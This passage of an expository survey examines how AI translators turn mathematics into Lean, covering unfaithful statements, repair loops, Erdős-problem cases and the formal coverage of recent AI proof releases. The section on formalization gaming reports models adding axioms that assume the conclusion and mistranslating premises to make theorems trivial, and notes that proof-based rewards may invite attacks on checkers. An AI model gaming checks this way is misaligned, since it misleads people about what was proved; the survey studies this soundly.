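The staged system instead states that an answer exists, but a prover can sometimes prove this without working out the answer. For example, "How many primes are below 100?" becomes "there is a number n equal to the number of primes below 100", and a prover can choose n to be "the number of primes below 100" without counting anything. Lee and colleagues leave a blank definition for the answer, which a solver can similarly fill by restating the question, as in "the order of this element". They therefore run a separate script that checks whether the submitted answer has an acceptable form.

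Models also use placeholders for concepts they can't express. For example, if a model defines "constructible with straightedge and compass" as `True`, the theorem that the regular 17-gon is constructible becomes trivial. Lee and colleagues searched for eleven suspicious patterns of this sort, including conclusions and hypotheses that were just `True`, and found them in only 0.6% to 4.6% of the single-attempt systems' declarations, so most unfaithful statements look like ordinary mathematics.

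One such statement concerns logarithms of complex functions. The textbook's theorem is that an analytic function g on a domain has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and takes every loop in the domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The GPT-5.2 agent wrote the second condition as "for every loop γ there is a loop γ₀ that can shrink to a point". This doesn't require γ₀ to be the image of γ under g, so a loop that stays at one point always satisfies it. The Lean statement therefore implies that every g that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without 0.

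### Compiling and repairing

A repair loop sends Lean's error messages back to the model until the code compiles. If the model can't find the Mathlib name for a concept in a hypothesis, it can keep searching, replace the concept with a simpler one, or delete the hypothesis. Any of these may remove the error, and a loop that stops when the code compiles doesn't favor searching over the other two. Zhang and colleagues' agent worked much like this. They prompted it to check faithfulness, but a run ended as soon as Lean accepted the file.

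To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with and without different tools. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Without tools, 54 of the 227 statements compiled and 45 were accepted. With Lean's feedback alone, 203 compiled and 127 were accepted. Feedback produced many more accepted translations, but it also increased the number that compiled but failed the judges' check from 9 to 76. When the agent could also look up Mathlib's definitions, 57 compiled but failed the check.

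These figures don't prove that repair changed the meaning. Only 8 of the 45 translations that passed without feedback failed with it, and the statements that needed repair may have been harder to translate. Zhang and colleagues also report that the pass rate fell from 82.9% for runs of one or two steps to 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. But runs that never compiled count as failures, and the four settings with feedback had 111 such runs. If all 111 were among the longest runs, then 18 of the 46 longest runs that did compile passed, or 39%.

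The comparison of GPT-5 with Codex, which uses the same underlying model, is more suggestive. The judge found wrong mathematical objects in 14% of GPT-5's files and 6% of Codex's, but missing hypotheses rose from 10% to 15%, and conclusions that were too weak rose from 10% to 17%. One would expect this if some repairs worked by deleting content, although Codex may differ from plain GPT-5 in other ways.

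Hirtz and colleagues found less drift. When Qwen had the problem's solution, a loop using only compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled from 73% to 96%. Among those that compiled, the share that an AI judge considered faithful rose from 74% to 77%. In the staged system without solutions, the compiler-only loop lowered that share from 48% to 45%, while a loop that also criticised the statement's meaning raised it to 53%. A compiler-only loop therefore doesn't always make translations less faithful, but it does nothing to favour the right meaning over a wrong one that also compiles.

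### A lemma in the Prime Number Theorem project

Terence Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026) describes a misformalization in a collaborative Lean project on the prime number theorem and related results. According to Tao, the project needed an inequality for its work on least common multiples, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated it from the informal text into Lean. The Lean version compiled and "looked" right to Tao, who later blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully enough. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover, proved the Lean version very quickly.

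A contributor then pointed out that several divisions used natural numbers where the text meant real numbers. As a result, n^(3/2) meant n¹, because natural-number division rounds 3/2 down to 1. Tao approved a change that corrected the statement and removed AlphaProof's proof, and he opened a new task to prove the intended inequality. He observed that a person might have been suspicious of how easy the lemma was to prove or how oddly it was stated, while an AI tool might not notice.

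Tao considered the error a minor delay. He argued that somebody would eventually have found it when trying to use the lemma in a later proof, as long as the final theorems were correctly stated.

To test this argument, suppose the lemma was meant to give a lower bound, f(n) ≥ n^(3/2). The faulty version gives only f(n) ≥ n, so a later proof that needs the larger bound will fail. If the lemma was instead meant to give an upper bound, f(n) ≤ n^(3/2), the faulty version, f(n) ≤ n, is stronger than intended. If that version is true, later proofs will work and the mistake may go unnoticed. The final theorem is safe in both cases because the kernel checks every step leading to it.

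The argument therefore supports trusting a correctly stated final theorem, but not necessarily the lemmas. An AI prover may prove the final theorem another way and leave the faulty lemma unused in the library, where its name could mislead someone later. The argument also fails if the final theorem contains the same mistake as the lemma. If both use natural-number division for 3/2, or rely on the same wrong definition, the lemma may still work in the theorem's proof. The argument also does not apply to a headline theorem or benchmark problem that no later proof uses.

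### Sensitivity to wording

A reliable translator should give equivalent results for two phrasings of the same theorem. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025), an early test of this, found that rewording often changed whether the output compiled. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paraphrases raised the compilation rate on ProofNet from 37% to 47%. But they came from AI translations of the formal statements back into English, so they may have been clearer or closer to Lean than the original problems. The study also measured word overlap with a reference, but it did not measure faithfulness.

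*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) tested four OpenAI models and three small open models on problems from ProofNet and miniF2F, using fixed rules to make smaller changes in wording, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". Most of the inconsistency came from code that failed to compile rather than from a change in meaning. On ProofNet, between 34% and 50% of the failures involved a name that doesn't exist in Mathlib, such as `SimpleGroup` for `IsSimpleGroup`. When both versions compiled, they were mostly equivalent.

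The paper reports that the two versions agreed in 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, but this conflicts with its own definition of consistency. It counts a pair as inconsistent if either version fails to compile, and both versions compiled in at most 21% of pairs for any of the OpenAI models, so the consistency rates for those models can't exceed 21%. This strengthens the finding that compilation was the main problem, but it leaves little evidence about whether rewording changes a translation's meaning, since both versions compiled in only 106 of the 1,109 ProofNet pairs. Two equivalent translations can also share a mistake. Translations from newer models compile far more often, so these results can't show how much rewording now affects meaning.

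### Measured error rates

The figures below come from different problems and different judges, so they don't form a ranking. In the first row, the judge rated files whether or not they compiled, while in the others a statement had to compile to count as faithful.

| System | Material | Compiled | Judged faithful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1,966 algebra exercises | 95.5% | 51.2% of files | Claude Opus 4.7 |
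| Sage with Qwen3.6-27B | 175 olympiad problems | 83.4% | 60.0% | Gemma4-31B |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 227 textbook statements | 23.8% | 19.8% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 agent | The same 227 | 87.2% | 57.7% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Aristotle | 59 of the 227 | 89.8% | 79.7% | Majority of three people |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | The same 227 | 94.3% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | The same 227 | 96.0% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 |

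The GPT-5.2 agent's result has had the most human checking. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the AI judges, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful, or 23.8% of all 227 statements. An expert also checked 70 translations that had passed and agreed with the judges on 67.

Most of the apparent errors by the two newest models were mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and they classified only 4 as translation errors. Some of the translations Opus reviewed were its own. In one case, GPT-5.2 had given scores of 10 and 2 to textually identical statements from the two newest models.

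Rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose that a share e of the compiling translations is unfaithful, and that the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

With f and m both at 10%, this is 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. The 83.3% in the table therefore probably understates how well the new models did. Their true error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

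Human labels contain errors too. Lean checks showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One of them used Mathlib's infinite sum for a series that the textbook didn't assume to be absolutely convergent.

### From single statements to whole theories

All these tests rely heavily on Mathlib, which already defines most of the concepts in a university textbook. When a definition is missing, the translator has to write it. One of Dummit and Foote's exercises involves the Frobenius group of order 20, which Mathlib lacked. Lee and colleagues defined it by two generators, u and v, with

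u⁴ = 1, v⁵ = 1 and uvu⁻¹ = v².

Replacing v² with v³ gives an isomorphic group, but replacing it with v⁴ gives a different group that also has 20 elements. Lean accepts all three definitions, so the translator has to distinguish changes that preserve the group from changes that don't.

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what translating a whole theory requires, using Euclidean geometry as an example. The lowest layer contains primitive notions, such as points, and their axioms. The next defines angles, triangles and other objects in terms of those notions. Another supplies the notation and basic lemmas needed to state and prove the target theorems in the top layer. The best method the paper cites correctly translated 71.4% of the geometry statements in the top layer, after people had written all the layers below. Specialist training on Mathlib didn't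 help with unfamiliar definitions. Goedel-Formalizer-V2 scored 0% on a geometry benchmark outside Mathlib, while the general model it was trained from scored 20.6%.

Min and colleagues wrote that no current method attempted the lower layers, and that large AI formalizations relied on detailed human plans that split the mathematics into small lemmas. AI systems have since produced much larger libraries, including the 250,000 lines behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Such a library is harder to check than separate statements, because a mistake in one definition affects every theorem that uses it. If each definition independently had a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 definitions used by a theorem were right would be only 36%.

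Later proofs will expose some of those mistakes, as in Tao's argument, but only where they clash with something correctly stated. Automatic comparison is also difficult, since two libraries may define the same concept differently, and someone has to relate the definitions before comparing theorems. Min and colleagues found no benchmark for whole theories, and the only dedicated benchmark for definitions contained just 86.

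## How proof search and rewards favour faulty statements

The error rates in the last section cover every statement a translator writes. People mostly hear about the statements that an AI system went on to prove, and faulty statements can be far more common among those.

### The selection effect

Suppose that a share e of the statements in a collection is faulty, and that a prover can prove a share p of the faulty statements and a share q of the faithful ones. The share of its proofs that concern faulty statements is then

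e·p / (e·p + (1 − e)·q).

In an example with invented numbers, 10% of 1,000 formalized open problems are faulty. The prover can prove half of the faulty ones, which were easier than intended, but only 3% of the faithful ones. It therefore proves 50 faulty statements and 27 faithful ones, so about 65% of its 77 proofs are of faulty statements.

The share falls as the prover gets better at faithful statements. With the other two numbers unchanged, the formula gives:

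| Faithful statements the prover can prove | Share of its proofs that concern faulty statements |
|---|---|
| 3% | 65% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% |

Finding a proof multiplies the odds that a statement is faulty by p/q. If p and q are equal, a proof is no evidence for or against the statement's faithfulness.

A missing hypothesis often makes a statement false rather than easier to prove. But tasks based on open problems usually accept a disproof as well as a proof, so a statement that is false for a silly reason can also give an easy success.

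Google DeepMind's experience with open problems fits the top of the table. Its prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements across the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations.

Proof search is much less able to favour faulty statements when AI can usually solve the problems. An audit of 100 statements from the same collection, none of them open problems, found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Claude Opus 5, using Lean and other tools, proved 68 of the 100. Since four of the 14 are impossible to prove, at most 10 of the 68 proofs (15%) can be of statements that the audit found unfaithful, which is about the same as their 14% share of the whole set.

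The effect is harder to judge for the 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open*. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, but the study used the AI-written Lean statements without further review. The study acknowledges that some statements are probably misformalized and that those are likely easier to resolve. If 25 statements (5%) were faulty and the model resolved them all, they would make up 17% of its successes.

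The team that produced those statements, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), checked its own results more closely. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, they required their prover to show first that each definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. They report proofs of 44 conjectures that a manual review found correctly formalized and previously unproven. *OEIS Open* takes this to mean that the review found no misformalizations, but the wording also allows that the review discarded some proofs.

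### When the prover receives a fixed statement

A prover that receives a finished statement can't weaken it, and can gain only an easier task from a fault. Its use of the fault need not be intentional, because the search stops at the first proof that Lean accepts, and a proof through a loophole is often shorter than a proof of the intended statement.

The best-documented cases come from the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of questions in number theory and combinatorics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and *Formal Conjectures* includes Lean versions of many of them.

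In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, a question about sums of powers. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the Lean statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two problem collections from 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to cover it.

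The later version lacked a key hypothesis. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem and it found a proof within hours. Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős had miswritten the question, though he found it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy argument.

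The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the same argument works without it. The important weakness was in Erdős's own text, so comparing the Lean code with that text would not have revealed it.

Problem 728 also had a gap in its source. Given positive constants ε and C, it asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!,

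where a and b are larger than εn and a + b is larger than n + C log n. For ε below 1, one can take a = b = n. Both products are then (n!)², and 2n exceeds n + C log n once n is large. *Formal Conjectures* now also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n for a second constant C′, which rules out this answer for all large n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, writes up a proof of a version with two such constants. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found it, and Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI.

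An ambiguous word can have the same effect as a missing condition. The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. If this share never settles to a limit, the set has no density, but it still has an upper and a lower density, which are roughly the highest and lowest levels the share keeps returning to.

Problem 125 is whether the sums a + b have positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system, AlphaProof Nexus, first settled this for ordinary density. The question on Bloom's site was then changed to lower density, and the system proved that the lower density is 0. The second result is stronger, because a set could lack a positive density simply by having no density.

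In part (i) of problem 741, the choice of density changes the answer. The problem asks whether a set A whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts so that the pairwise sums within each part also have positive density. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 benchmark paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that AlphaProof Nexus proved the answer is no for ordinary density and yes for upper density. The version for lower density was still open.

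Both problems are among the nine successes that Tsoukalas and colleagues report from 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. After each success, experts on their team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, and they consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

Problem 138 shows why the count changes. It concerns the van der Waerden numbers W(k), which come from a question about colouring whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus proved that W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without bound. The version that Bloom thinks best captures the problem's spirit is much stronger and says that W(k)^(1/k) grows without bound. The sequence k², for example, meets the first condition, since its differences are 2k + 1, but fails the second, since its k-th root approaches 1. Erdős posed the weaker question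 too, and Tsoukalas and colleagues label it a variant, so this isn't a misformalization. But a reader who saw only "Erdős 138, solved" would wrongly think the stronger statement had been proved.

AlphaProof Nexus also took a problem from Ben Green's list of open problems and proved a version with real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The system couldn't immediately prove the complex version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the system proved that the counterexample works.

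### When one system writes the statement and the proof

A system that writes its own statement can turn a hard theorem into an easy one just by retrying. Suppose a program drafts independent translations of a theorem until it can prove one of them. At the invented rates used earlier, each draft has a 5% chance of being faulty and provable, and a 2.7% chance of being faithful and provable. If the program runs long enough, it will almost certainly find a proof, and there is a 65% chance that the statement it proves is faulty.

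*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether language models exploit this freedom. It defines "formalization gaming" as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome and doesn't attribute intent to the model.

One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation, or answer that neither follows. Without a library of definitions to constrain it, a model could obtain a proof by adding a convenient axiom.

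In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer. In the "directed" condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem was run twice, once with "true" as the given answer and once with "false", so a faithful translation should yield a proof in at most one run. A "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

When the models wrote the translation and proof together, they rarely gamed the task. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of their true-or-false answers were correct. In the directed and nudged conditions, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs and considered the translation faithful in 95. The hint may have had some effect, since the judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 of these answers in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two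 conditions.

The models sometimes proved both "true" and "false" for the same problem. On the larger of the two datasets, this happened with 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and condition. Many of these cases came from errors in the dataset, such as contradictory premises. After Kim and colleagues excluded eight problems with such errors, 0 to 4 cases remained.

A second design separated translation from proof. The model wrote the axioms and theorem first, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%, while DeepSeek-R1 did so once. Of the 105 additions the judge classified, 59 assumed the conclusion. They tended to follow failed attempts at a proof.

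DeepSeek-R1's mistakes in this design came mainly from the translation stage. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A faithful derivation needs a rule connecting Tokyo with that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". It then answered "true", which matches the dataset's label. GPT-5 kept the two claims distinct, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

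Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's extra axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. The evidence against systematic gaming therefore has limits. Kim and colleagues looked mainly at wrong or contradictory answers, and an unfaithful translation that gives the right answer is easier to miss. They also acknowledge that the split design may have caused some of the faults, because a model that found a bad translation in the second stage could not go back and correct it.

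### When training rewards accepted proofs

Kim and colleagues prompted existing models and did not train any. Training can compound the selection effect. Suppose that developers train a translator on its own output, keeping only the statements that a prover proved, and that the resulting model makes faulty statements as often as they occur in that training data. Each round then multiplies the odds of a faulty statement by p/q, which is about 17 in the illustration. The share of faulty translations rises from 10% to 65% after one round and to 97% after two.

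Real training is less crude than this, and q should rise as the prover improves. But as long as faulty statements are easier to prove and the reward depends only on whether a proof passes, training pushes the translator towards them. This happens even if the model can't tell faithful statements from faulty ones, so again we needn't assume intent. Kim and colleagues compare formalization gaming to "specification gaming", in which an AI system meets the literal objective but violates its intended meaning.

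If people supply the statements and training affects only the prover, the prover can't learn to write weaker ones. It could still learn habits that help mainly on faulty statements, such as looking first for a contradiction among the hypotheses. Adding a faithfulness score to the reward would help, but training would then also favour any unfaithful statements that the scorer wrongly approves. A reward for accepted proofs may also encourage attacks on the checking software, so careful evaluators recheck each submission in an isolated environment.

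### How two collections vet their statements

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors also write test lemmas, which are simple facts that should follow if a new definition is right. Under one early definition, a polynomial had odd coefficients only if the coefficient of every power of x was odd. No polynomial qualifies, because all coefficients above the degree are 0, which is even. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have revealed the mistake. Tests and other basic facts about definitions now make up 36% of the collection's statements.

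A proof or disproof of an open conjecture triggers another manual inspection. The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations in total. They value AI proofs of faulty statements because they reveal the errors. For example, a draft of problem 918 asked for a very large infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs exactly countably infinitely many colours. A subgraph without edges needs only one colour, so the answer is trivially no. Commenters on Bloom's site noticed this, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution even when subgraphs must keep all the edges between their vertices. The maintainers then corrected the wording to "at most", as in one of the original papers.

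This is a good argument for running provers on a collection before relying on it. In the illustration, someone who reviewed the 77 proved statements would find 50 of the 100 faulty ones, whereas someone who reviewed 77 statements at random would find about eight. But the other 50 would remain, and provers don't help much with faults that leave a statement as hard as before, like seven of the 14 in the audit. The method also depends on somebody inspecting the proof before announcing a solution. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested testing AI on all of *Formal Conjectures* and reporting every success, failure and misformalized statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran their system on all the Erdős statements then available, and give problems 125 and 741(i) as examples of misformalizations that it helped to detect and fix.

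Adamczewski and Bloom vetted a smaller set. Bloom looked for the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems and chose 65, which became 68 Lean conjectures. Fifty of these come from *Formal Conjectures*. Where it offered several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the most representative one. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. If a problem allowed several readings, he chose the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

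The test results also suggest that these statements have few easy loopholes. A model could succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, so a fault that made a statement trivially true or trivially false should have been easy to exploit. But with a budget of $300 per conjecture, four of the five models resolved none of the 68, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. It also made two to five attempts at each of 56 others without success. Bloom wrote informal explanations of the proofs for the five resolved conjectures, so other mathematicians can compare the results with what Erdős asked.

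## What the formal code covered in large AI proof releases

A formal statement can express a result faithfully and still be read as covering more than that result. This happened with three releases of AI-written mathematics from OpenAI in late 2026. In each case the formal theorem may well be exactly right, but it is hard to tell how much of the announcement it supports.

| Release | Announced | Formal theorem | Not covered |
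|---|---|---|---|
| Lech's conjecture (October) | A proof of the whole conjecture | Corollary 5.4 of the paper | The rest of the argument for the conjecture |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | A fluid starting from rest, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speed in finite time | For some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no well-behaved solution lasts forever | Fluids without an external force; the paper's own proof |
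| Four-dimensional spheres (December) | Infinitely many "exotic" spheres, with further properties | At least one exotic sphere exists | The number of such spheres, their properties, and the lead paper's proof |

### 722 papers and 290 formalized theorems

OpenAI published the largest of these releases on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release's 722 papers deal with 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company gave to an unreleased model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27%. So a paper listed under a famous problem may cover only part of that problem, regardless of how much of the paper the Lean code covers.

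OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. This was weaker than the claim in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied a smaller release in August and reported a Lean certificate for each argument. The October repository also carries a warning that some unformalized results "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats this warning and puts a "Lean" badge on every family of papers that has a formalization, but the badge doesn't show which theorem in the family Lean has checked.

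Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the informal ones. A month later, on his blog Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. He suspects that OpenAI published before some formalizations were finished, but stresses that OpenAI never claimed that they were all complete and had only offered the code to accompany the papers.

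Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done the necessary checks for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. His count therefore doesn't show that the other 250 or so statements are faithful.

A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) said he believed the formal code also covered only part of the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates spaces to a kind of higher-dimensional algebra. He gave no details.

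Partial coverage matters more in a release like this one because the papers build on each other. One paper extends a famous result about integer equations to show that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other papers from the release. If the code for a paper covers only an intermediate result, anyone who cites the main theorem is relying on steps that Lean hasn't checked. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to Buzzard, the three papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

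Some of the code states a headline result in a form people can read quickly. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but far beyond anything known before. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Mathlib's junk value at the point 1 does no harm even if the statement doesn't exclude that point, because the value isn't 0. The paper proves the same bound for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Anyone citing the Lean code for this broader result would first need to check that the nine lines include it.

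### Lech's conjecture and Corollary 5.4

Paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, is Buzzard's worked example of a gap. The conjecture is about local rings, which algebraists use to study a geometric object near a single point. Each local ring R has a multiplicity e(R), a positive whole number that is 1 at a smooth point and usually larger at a singular one. The curve y² = x³, for example, has a sharp cusp at the origin, and its multiplicity there is 2. Lech conjectured in 1960 that if S is a flat local extension of R, then

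e(R) ≤ e(S).

"Flat" means, roughly, that S varies over R without sudden jumps. The conjecture would be false without this condition. For example, setting x = t² and y = t³ embeds the cusp's ring in the ring of power series in t. This extension isn't flat, and the multiplicity drops from 2 to 1 because the larger ring describes a smooth point.

The paper claims Lech's inequality for all flat local extensions, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, the parameters algebraists usually use to divide such a problem into cases. The Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which readers can rely on as firmly as any other theorem checked in Lean. The argument from that corollary to Lech's inequality exists only in the written proof, so the Lean check would not detect a sign error there.

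Nothing in the file that states the corollary is misleading. The file's name, `DuttaDomain`, doesn't mention Lech, and the file sits in a folder of statements for a comparator. The file doesn't include the paper's main theorem, so the comparator would return the same favourable result whether that theorem were true or false.

### What the Navier–Stokes theorem states

With the Navier–Stokes equations, the formal theorem does match the headline result, but the headline is easy to misread. The equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

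∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and f is an external force. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a proof of any one of four statements about these equations.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every suitable smooth start has a smooth solution for all time |
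| B | A periodic box | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth | For some smooth start and force, there is no such solution |
| D | A periodic box | Smooth | The same as C |

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. It had assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the project began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

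A and C could both be true, because C allows an external force and A does not. OpenAI's theorem solves the Clay problem as Clay posed it, but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force. Hales uses the more exact name "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" in his list of formalized theorems.

OpenAI also proved in Lean that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no external force. This theorem requires zero viscosity and the Navier–Stokes theorem requires a force, so neither applies to a viscous fluid with no external force. A reader who combined the two headlines might wrongly think that they settled the unforced Navier–Stokes case.

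Allowing a force f would make the problem trivial if f did not have to stay smooth. One could take any incompressible velocity field whose speed becomes infinite at time T, set the pressure to 0, and choose f to balance the equation. The field is then a solution by construction, but f normally becomes infinite at time T as well. The hard part is making the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that f stays smooth while the speed grows without bound.

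Smoothness of the force is therefore the first thing to check in a Lean version of C, because a statement that required f to be smooth only before the breakdown would be far easier to prove. A separate Lean formulation of the Clay problem, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, requires the force to be smooth for all times t ≥ 0. It also requires the starting velocity and all its derivatives to fall off faster than any inverse power of the distance. Readers can check OpenAI's statement against this one.

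According to the documentation of OpenAI's Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the formal theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with uniformly bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. The periodic version is the same without the energy condition.

That condition excludes some peculiar solutions in unbounded space. A fluid that starts at rest with no force acting on it can stay at rest, but the equations also allow all of it to accelerate together, with velocity a(t) everywhere and pressure −a′(t)·x. This solution is smooth for any smooth a with a(0) = 0, but its kinetic energy is infinite. Clay's wording rules out such solutions, so the energy condition belongs in the Lean theorem.

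The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts from rest and whose speed becomes unbounded in finite time. The formal theorem, as the documentation describes it, is less specific, because it does not specify the starting velocity or how a solution fails.

Getting from the abstract to statement C also requires a proof of uniqueness. Even if the solution u becomes unbounded at time T, a different solution v with the same initial state and the same force might avoid the breakdown. Uniqueness rules this out because any smooth solution of bounded energy must agree with u up to time T, so v would also become unbounded and could not be smooth at T. The paper proves this in Lemma 10.5, which is one of the places where the paper and the Lean code differ.

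### A paper proof and a Lean proof that differ

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after the announcement, described a new use for Lean as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they have a readable proof. In the comments, one reader asked how certain the result was, given that Lean can have bugs. Another thought a mistake in coding the statement was more likely than a bug, and presumed that somebody had carefully checked the statement by then. Neither asked whether the Lean proof followed the paper.

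Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, did ask, and found that in at least two places it does not. They introduce the problem with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and suppose that someone argues that p(x) ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 because

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

The factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 but p(0) = 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean has verified the theorem, but the user's proof is still wrong.

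Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a two-dimensional torus, a square with opposite edges glued together. Given a smooth function F with average 0, the task is to find a function φ with average 0 such that

(√2 − 1)·∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

and to bound the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F. In the paper, derivatives of F up to order m + 4 suffice. The corresponding Lean theorem uses order m + 5.

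To see where these numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation divides each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this number is never 0 unless k is, but it can be as small as about 1/|k|. The division can therefore enlarge a coefficient by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to another |k|ᵐ or so. On the other side, if the derivatives of F up to order s are bounded, its coefficients are at most a constant times |k|⁻ˢ. The derivatives of φ are then at most a constant times

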